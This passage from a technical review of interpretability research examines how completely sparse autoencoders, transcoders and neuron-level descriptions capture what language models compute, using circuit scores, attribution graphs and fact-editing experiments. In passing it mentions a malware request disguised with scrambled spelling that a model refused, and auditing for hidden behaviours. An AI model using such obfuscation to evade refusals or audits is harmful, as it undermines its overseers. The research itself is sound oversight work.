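For example, if two dictionaries of 100,000 features have 30,000 in common, the estimated total is $100{,}000^2 / 30{,}000 \approx 333{,}000$ features, so each dictionary would cover about 30 percent. When the dictionaries are the same size, the estimated coverage always equals the fraction of features they share.

The figure is unreliable because SAEs are more likely to find common features than rare ones. Two runs therefore tend to find the same features, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Suppose the model has 30,000 common features that every run finds and 10 million rare ones, from which each run picks 70,000 at random. The two runs would share all the common features and about 490 rare ones. The formula would give about 328,000 features and 30 percent coverage, when the true coverage is 1 percent.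 Features that no SAE can find make the underestimate worse.

Real data show this problem. The table applies the formula to the Gemini dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained with two seeds.

| Entries in each dictionary | Shared features | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | about 560 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | about 4,700 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | about 60,000 | 54% |

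The estimated total grows a hundredfold as the dictionaries get larger, even though the model is the same in every row. A sound method would give roughly the same total each time. The smallest pair of dictionaries looks almost complete only because both runs found the same common features.

The formula also assumes that there are fixed units to count. If two dictionaries describe the same region with different directions, they share few features even though neither lacks the information, which raises the estimated total and lowers the estimated coverage. If they shared no features, the estimated total would be infinite, even if both dictionaries reconstructed everything. Entries that correspond to nothing in the model have the same effect when they differ between runs. But if both runs learn the same false unit, such as "red circle", it counts as a match and inflates the coverage estimate.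 Stitching could help, because adding an unmatched feature to the other dictionary should reduce the error only if that dictionary lacked the information.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as a match. A stricter threshold leaves fewer shared features, which raises the estimated total and lowers the estimated coverage. For the BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens, 67 percent of features had a consistent partner in the reference dictionary, but only 2 percent passed the 0.7 threshold. The estimated number of features in the model would be 1.5 times the size of either dictionary under the first rule and 45 times under the second.

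## Do the features carry the behaviour? Causal tests

A feature that appears in every training run may still have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change or remove features while the model runs and observe the output. These causal tests come closest of all the designs to measuring coverage, because they can show how much of a behaviour remains when the model is limited to the dictionary's features.

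### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues attached SAEs to many places in a model and treated every feature and every error term as a node, meaning a part of the computation. A sparse feature circuit is the set of nodes with the largest effect on one chosen behaviour, along with the connections between them.

Their main test case was agreement between subject and verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To find the nodes responsible, the researchers used pairs of inputs that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the plural verb, for example $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The effect of a node with value $a$ on the singular input $x$ is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value $a'$ that it has on the plural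 input:

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a \to a') - m(x) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the node changes, to estimate the effect of all nodes at once. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They then kept every node whose estimated effect was above a threshold.

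They scored each circuit $C$ by running the model with every node outside it fixed at its average value. If $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all nodes fixed in this way, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the average preference for the correct verb is 3 in the full model, 1 with every node fixed, and 2 with only the nodes outside the circuit fixed. Fixing every node lowers the preference by 2, and the circuit recovers 1 of that, so the faithfulness is 0.5.

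A faithful circuit might still have a backup elsewhere in the model. The completeness score therefore applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, $M \setminus C$. The ideal score is 0, meaning the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (features and error terms) that preserve most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
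| Neurons that preserve half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes to remove to eliminate it | a few | a few |
| Neurons to remove to eliminate it | hundreds | thousands |

In these figures from 2024 and 2025, feature circuits have far fewer nodes than neuron circuits, but the node count overstates how compact they are. A neuron is a single number, while an error node is a whole vector that can contain any number of missing features. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a later study of one agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, likewise found that removing the residual errors completely destroyed performance.

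The two kinds of error differ because an MLP's error affects only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, while an error in the stream itself can contain information from any earlier layer. Removing errors at successive layers also compounds the loss.

Removing a few features also eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error terms left in place. The features and the errors were both necessary, which can happen when a computation depends on the two in combination. For example, if the output were the product of one number from the features and another from the errors, removing either would reduce it to zero. A good completeness score therefore shows that the circuit is necessary for the behaviour, but only a high faithfulness score without error nodes would show that the features are enough to produce it.

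The scores also cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the early nodes because these tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit. The circuits they interpreted by hand were smaller than those in the table, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detected the number of the subject, others detected where the intervening clause began and ended, and a third group promoted the matching verb form. This is a sensible account of agreement, but each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it preserved about a fifth of the behaviour.

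A low score may be due to the search picking the wrong nodes rather than to a flaw in the dictionary. *RelP* (2025) used the same Pythia SAEs but a different method of estimating each node's effect, and obtained more faithful circuits when it left out the attention and MLP errors.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Features did better on a narrower task, the biography classifier from the debate between Marks and Nanda. Marks and colleagues trained it to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then found the 67 features behind the Pythia version's decisions and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table shows accuracy on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Guessing would give 50 percent.

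| Version of the Pythia classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The retrained version is the most informative about coverage. It learned from the same biased examples as the original, so it could have gone back to using gender if the remaining features or the error terms still represented it clearly. It hardly used gender, which suggests that the removed features had carried most of the gender information the classifier relied on. Gender was an easy case, however, since deleting gendered words also worked well.

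Attempts to explain more varied behaviour were less successful. *Not explaining GPT-2 small forward passes* describes an effort to replicate the circuit method and use it to explain how GPT-2 processed particular inputs. The researchers concluded that ordinary SAEs, each trained on one location, could not be combined into full explanations. They thought working explanations would probably need components that span several layers.

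### Transcoders and the replacement model

Transcoders are better suited than SAEs to tracing computation from layer to layer. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and calculate from the weights how much one feature contributes to another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ is the list of feature values at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

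$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

where each matrix $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that features at layer $k$ add at layer $\ell$. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's predictions, while leaving the attention blocks unchanged, produces what is called a replacement model. This is a demanding test of coverage because nothing corrects the transcoder's errors. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts.

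The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The transcoder's reconstruction error was fairly small, averaging about 11.5 percent, but errors accumulate from layer to layer. Each layer of the replacement model also receives slightly wrong inputs of a kind the transcoder was not trained on.

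### Why the local version matches exactly

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the prediction, and add it back:

$$y_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell + (y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell)$$

They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The result is a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a full replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions, while the local one preserves the original MLP outputs.

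The local model exactly reproduces every activation and output on its prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder. If a transcoder predicted zero everywhere, the corrections would equal the MLP outputs. Similarly, the equation for an SAE's reconstruction error holds for any dictionary. The exact match is therefore not evidence of coverage, which depends on how much the corrections contribute to the model's output.

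Ameisen and colleagues show this in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. Its connections measure how much each node directly contributes to later ones. Because everything else is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. The corrections appear as error nodes, which are opaque because they affect other nodes but have no inputs or labels of their own.

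The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the final digit and for the approximate size of the sum. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. Interventions like these support a graph's overall structure better than its details.

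Wider tests gave similar results. For pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same change in the local model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After many layers the effects differed much more, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did not reduce the difference. Two models can produce exactly the same output for a prompt and still respond differently to a change, so they may not compute the answer in the same way.

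In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Two scores for the same graph

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the exact definitions. First, they convert the contributions to each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether a contribution is positive or negative. For a node $v$, let $f_v$ be the share that comes from features or prompt tokens, and let $w_v$ be the node's total influence on the output through all paths, with the output itself given a weight of 1. Then

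$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

This score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Its ideal value is 1, unlike the completeness score for sparse feature circuits, which is a different measure with an ideal value of 0.

The replacement score follows influence all the way back from the output. Every path ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, and the score is the share that ends at the prompt:

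$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{prompt tokens}} w_e$$

A chain of five steps shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose every node in the chain gets 0.9 of its input from the node before it and 0.1 from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, however long the chain is. But only 0.9 of the influence survives each step, so the replacement score is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported almost exactly this combination for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They compared four ways of choosing which features are active in a cross-layer transcoder. Their own design keeps the strongest features from all layers pooled together, so harder layers can have more active features. The scores are averages over 100 prompts.

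| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |

For the best design, errors directly supply about 10 percent of the input to a typical influential node, but 38 percent of the influence on the output starts from an error. The second figure is the one that matters for tracing an answer back to the prompt. The table also shows that variance explained is an imperfect guide to the replacement score. JumpReLU left the most variance unexplained but had the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

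Zhuo and colleagues also selected their prompts, keeping only those where the model correctly predicted the next token, the token was fairly rare and did not appear in the prompt, and the prediction was not too easy. The averages therefore exclude the model's mistakes.

### What the scores can hide

Because the scores use absolute values, they can understate the importance of an error. Suppose a feature receives 5 from one source, −4 from another and 1 from an error node. The error's share is 1 out of 10, so the feature's completeness is 0.9. But the signed contributions add up to 2, so removing the error would halve the total.

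The replacement score also depends on how many steps the graph has, which partly reflects the transcoder's design. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of single-layer ones. On one example prompt, completeness was similar (0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for single-layer), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the single-layer graph. Those lengths would explain most of the gap in replacement scores, since $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40.

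The shorter path may not be the one the model takes. For a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, the single-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced these to features in the first layer, which could act on all later layers directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a graph easier to read but could misrepresent the model. If the model does pass the information through a series of layers, the better replacement score comes partly from leaving out real steps. Friedman and Song (2026) report in *Circuit-Diff* that experiments on toy models with a known mechanism have also raised doubts about whether cross-layer transcoders recover it.

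### Editing one fact

Friedman and Song showed how differently the two scores can change when a dictionary stops fitting one part of a model. In September 2026 they used MEMIT, a method for making small changes to a model's weights, to replace single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They kept the transcoder that other researchers had trained on the original model and compared attribution graphs before and after each of 20 edits.

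On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The edit also affected rephrased prompts about the same fact. Neither score changed much on prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about other subjects, so the transcoder had lost coverage of the edited fact but still worked for similar facts.

A single weak link could produce this pattern. In the five-step chain above, suppose that the node nearest the prompt now gets only 0.45 of its input from the prompt, with the rest coming from an error node. The replacement score becomes

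$$0.9^4 \times 0.45 \approx 0.30$$

which is a fall of about 0.3. The completeness score falls only from 0.90 to about 0.83, because the other four nodes are unaffected and have more weight. The location of the edits fits this explanation, since MEMIT changes early layers and the new features for the Eiffel Tower appeared mostly at the last token of its name. But Friedman and Song did not trace the fall in the scores to a single step.

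They also trained the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text from Wikipedia, but this did not restore the replacement score. A single fact makes up a tiny part of such text, so repairing that gap would barely lower the training loss, just as learning a rare concept barely lowers the loss in ordinary SAE training. If further training of a model changed how it handled one dangerous subject, an older dictionary could likewise look almost as complete as before while no longer capturing the model's behaviour on that subject.

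### Is a single feature necessary?

Circuit scores describe many features together, but Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) tested features one at a time in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that each correspond to a single token, such as a number or a common noun, because it is clear what such a feature should do. They selected features whose directions closely matched the model's own vector for a token.

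For each feature, the researchers took passages on which it was active, subtracted its contribution from the activation, and let the model continue. They measured the change in the token's logit, which is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability. For comparison, they did the same with other features of similar average strength in the same SAE. They ran these tests at 208 layers in total, across seven combinations of a model and a collection of SAEs, using 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens.

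Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features at 178 of the 208 layers, after a correction for the number of tests. The table's last column shows how often the token kept its place in the model's ranking. The researchers read this ranking directly from the activation at the same layer. They counted a token as keeping its place if its rank number at most doubled, with an allowance for tokens already near the top.

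| Model | SAE collection | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

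The effects were consistent but small. For the Gemma Scope features of Gemma 2 2B, the average logit fell by 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. A fall of 0.262 multiplies the odds of the token by $e^{-0.262}$, or about 0.77, if other logits stay the same. Features for numbers had larger effects than most, with an average fall of 0.522 across all models, compared with 0.063 for ordinary nouns.

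The researchers chose these features because they point in the direction of the token's own vector, so some effect was expected. To control for this, they compared the single-token features with others that were equally well aligned with some token. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases. This is good evidence that the model uses many of these directions, at least a little. It doesn't extend directly to features for abstract concepts such as deception, because researchers can't say in advance which token those features should affect.

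### Why removal can understate a feature's role

Removing a feature can have little effect even when the feature is important, because other features may do the same job. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever the total support for it is above 4, and three features each contribute 3. Removing any one of them leaves 6, so the answer doesn't change and every feature looks unnecessary. Removing two leaves 3, and the answer disappears. Testing the features one at a time would therefore miss that together they account for all of the behaviour.

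Friedman and Song found that, for their edited facts, changing a single feature rarely had much effect on the answer, but changing a whole group at once did. They attribute the weak effect of single features to concepts being split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about parallel paths, such as the separate routes for the final digit and the size of a sum. A path can contribute to an answer even if the model could produce that answer without it.

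Redundancy also depends partly on the dictionary. In Gemma 3 1B, 91 percent of tokens kept their place after a Gemma Scope feature was removed, but only 68 percent did with the BatchTopK dictionaries. If one dictionary represents a token with one feature and another uses four, removing one of the four will do less damage even if both dictionaries cover the token equally well. Cho and colleagues could not identify what caused the differences between collections, but a controlled comparison suggested that it was not the choice between TopK and JumpReLU. They recommend repeating causal tests for each new set of SAEs.

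Removing a group of features together avoids some of these problems. The completeness test for sparse feature circuits does this, and would have revealed a backup for subject–verb agreement if one had existed outside the circuit. But researchers have to know which features belong in the group. If part of a concept is in the error term, removing every relevant feature in the dictionary could leave the behaviour intact, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that those features don't contribute to it.

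### What one prompt shows about others

An attribution graph describes one answer to one prompt. To describe a general ability, researchers have to check that the same features play the same role on other prompts, and often the features don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found that each feature was active on only some of them. Features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific.

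A feature can also matter on one prompt and hardly at all on a similar one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet written. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", which led it to write "an". Removing such features made the correct article less likely on prompts that needed "an" but had almost no effect on those that needed "a", probably because "a" is much more common and the model can choose it without planning ahead. Testing only the "a" prompts would have suggested that the planning features did nothing. Hanna and Ameisen also found that models did not use one circuit for all planning tasks.

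The model's answers to some prompts depend on steps that the graphs leave out. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. By default the graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has switched off a feature that would have prevented it.

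Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could make no errors on its training text and still have learned a different computation from the model's, so it could go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In their example, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. High average scores on ordinary text did not predict that the graph would fail on this prompt, and they don't rule out failures on other unusual, untested prompts.

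## Starting from the model's own neurons instead

In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons directly. An attribution graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs, because it uses the computation that a transcoder only approximates. Researchers still have to describe what the neurons do.

### A complete list of parts

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what an MLP neuron does in simple terms. It multiplies one fixed vector by its activation, which is a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and vector $w_i$, the MLP's output is

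$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Some models rescale this sum afterwards, but the sum has no error term. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Researchers can therefore list every part of its MLPs, which they cannot do for its underlying features.

But listing the neurons in a mechanism doesn't explain it, because the list would cover the mechanism just as well if nobody understood any of them. Researchers have to show that their descriptions of the neurons are accurate, meaning that they predict when each neuron is active and what it does, and complete, meaning that they leave out no important case. A description that leaves out one of a neuron's functions is the counterpart of a feature missing from an SAE's dictionary.

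In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in their small model. Neuron circuits later seemed to need far more nodes than feature circuits, but part of that gap came from the method used to find them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a better way of estimating each neuron's effect and found neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement that were about as small and faithful as those made of SAE features.

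### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition in neurons. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed full of neurons that mixed concepts arbitrarily. He blames problems in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After he applied later improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not mix unrelated ones.

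He attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect a related one, then another related to that. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", so the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only its first and last patterns.

In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and he says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing.

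Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested these ideas more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

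AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in several ways.

- In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In simulation, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could repair.
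- In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easy to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 percent of active passages and 95 percent of inactive ones. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also about 5,000 inactive ones, so only about 2 percent of the passages it flagged would be active.

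Simulation is the more demanding test. It resembles Leo Gao's proposal to run a model on activations simulated from written explanations. But scoring one neuron at a time doesn't show how the model would perform if simulations replaced all its neurons at once, because the errors might cancel or accumulate.

Neurons also need to be compared with other directions, because they aren't the only units that leave a zero remainder. Rotating all the neuron activations in a layer, and adjusting their output vectors to match, gives an equally exact sum made of different units. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline. If those directions had equally simple functions, there would be little reason to prefer neurons. One real difference is that the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to each rotated direction.

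### What a neuron writes

Researchers usually label a neuron based on the text that activates it. But a neuron can activate on unrelated inputs and still do the same thing each time, because it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of those inputs does not mention the name.

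Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. A description of a neuron's output can therefore be useful beyond the neuron's own layer.

The 1 percent figure covers only neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at once. A neuron might promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. It would never contribute both together, but a complete description would have to include both. Even at 1 percent, if a model used 100,000 neurons on a token, 1,000 of them would contribute unrelated concepts at once.

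Describing only a neuron's effect on the output would not be enough either. The description "adds John" leaves out when the neuron does so, and an auditor who wants to know what triggers a dangerous behaviour needs to know both what activates the neuron and how it affects the output.

### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

If neurons are already good units, some learned features may be copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders. They split each neuron into a positive and a negative half. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both matched those of the same half-neuron, with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

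In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. They accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations, respectively, because they were active more often than other features. They were far less common in early layers.

The researchers also built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the 50 or so most active half-neurons for each token and setting the rest to zero. They compared how accurately the two methods reconstructed the MLP's output, and how much the model's predictions changed when each reconstruction replaced the real output. They measured that change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

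Without correction, the reduced set of neurons did badly on both reconstruction and replacement. On Gemma 3 4B it left more than 100 percent of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always outputting the average. The researchers then trained a single linear map to adjust its output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the neurons still left much more variance unexplained than the transcoders did. Adding further terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not replacement. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to reduce reconstruction error without helping to preserve the model's predictions.

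A transcoder should also respond to small changes in its input the way the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these responses in one layer of Gemma 3 4B using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

Retraining gave a similar but weaker pattern. The table compares pairs of transcoders for the same layer that differed only in their seed.

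| Features in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Found in both runs and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only about twice as many reproducible features. The researchers point out that the 22,000 reproducible features are close in number to the layer's 20,480 half-neurons. But fewer than half of those features match a neuron, so the rest need another explanation.

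Transcoders also learn concepts that single neurons do not show clearly. The researchers chose the best feature for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of the phrases when the features came from a transcoder, and for almost none when they were neurons. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder features combined a few neurons into a clearer "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts as units. This may not matter for discovery, since a feature that corresponds to a concept can be useful even if the model has no single part for it.

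### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap respond to an old objection to neurons, that facts don't reside in any one of them. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

We can know what each neuron contributes without knowing which group of neurons is enough to produce an answer. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10 million prompts to find neurons that were repeatedly important together, then tested the groups on another 10 million.

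One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053.

In a closer look at 100 of the prompts where the group passed the tests, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated. This can also happen with SAE features.

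For 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, the search found a group of at most 128 neurons that could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The figure was 3.3 percent for at least 12 layers. The neurons cover the whole MLP computation by construction, but these small groups partly explain only about a tenth of the predictions. The true share could be higher, because the search may have missed groups and considered only the last token of each prompt. Some computations, though, may need too many neurons for any short explanation.

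### Weak activations bring a remainder back

The exact sum requires every neuron, including the many with weak activations. Descriptions work best for strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly less so when the examples came from the whole range. If researchers describe only a set $S$ of strong activations, the sum becomes

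$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i + r$$

where the remainder $r$ contains all the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues measured its importance by removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2, this would be a rise of 0.058, enough to lower the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent on a typical token. Like any splice cost, it is an average that could hide large failures on rare inputs.

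*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number kept for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. A full account of one prediction is therefore longer for the largest model than for the smallest.

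The same study points out that Goodfire's test left the expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent of the neurons in use, not 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The study had not yet checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model.

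Tigges and colleagues answer the objection about weak activations by arguing that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Their loss measurement supports this for average text. The remainder $r$ is also easier to investigate than an SAE's error, because it is a sum of known neurons. An auditor who suspects that $r$ contains something important can inspect each neuron, although there may be hundreds of thousands.

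### Rare inputs and attention

A description can be accurate on nearly all text and still omit a function that appears only in unusual cases. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Someone who saw only the common examples would label it "Colorado", and that label would score well on most tests.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this problem in a reply to both Goodfire works. People wanted interpretability partly to anticipate new and unexpected behaviour, so results depend on which prompts researchers use. Input synthesis is a partial answer, since it tests descriptions on text more extreme than any in the corpus. But the agent writes that text from the description, so it tests functions that somebody has already found.

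Neurons have an advantage when further training changes a model. After Friedman and Song edited facts in a model, their transcoder no longer fitted those facts. A list of neurons stays complete after such changes, even if some descriptions go out of date. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had.

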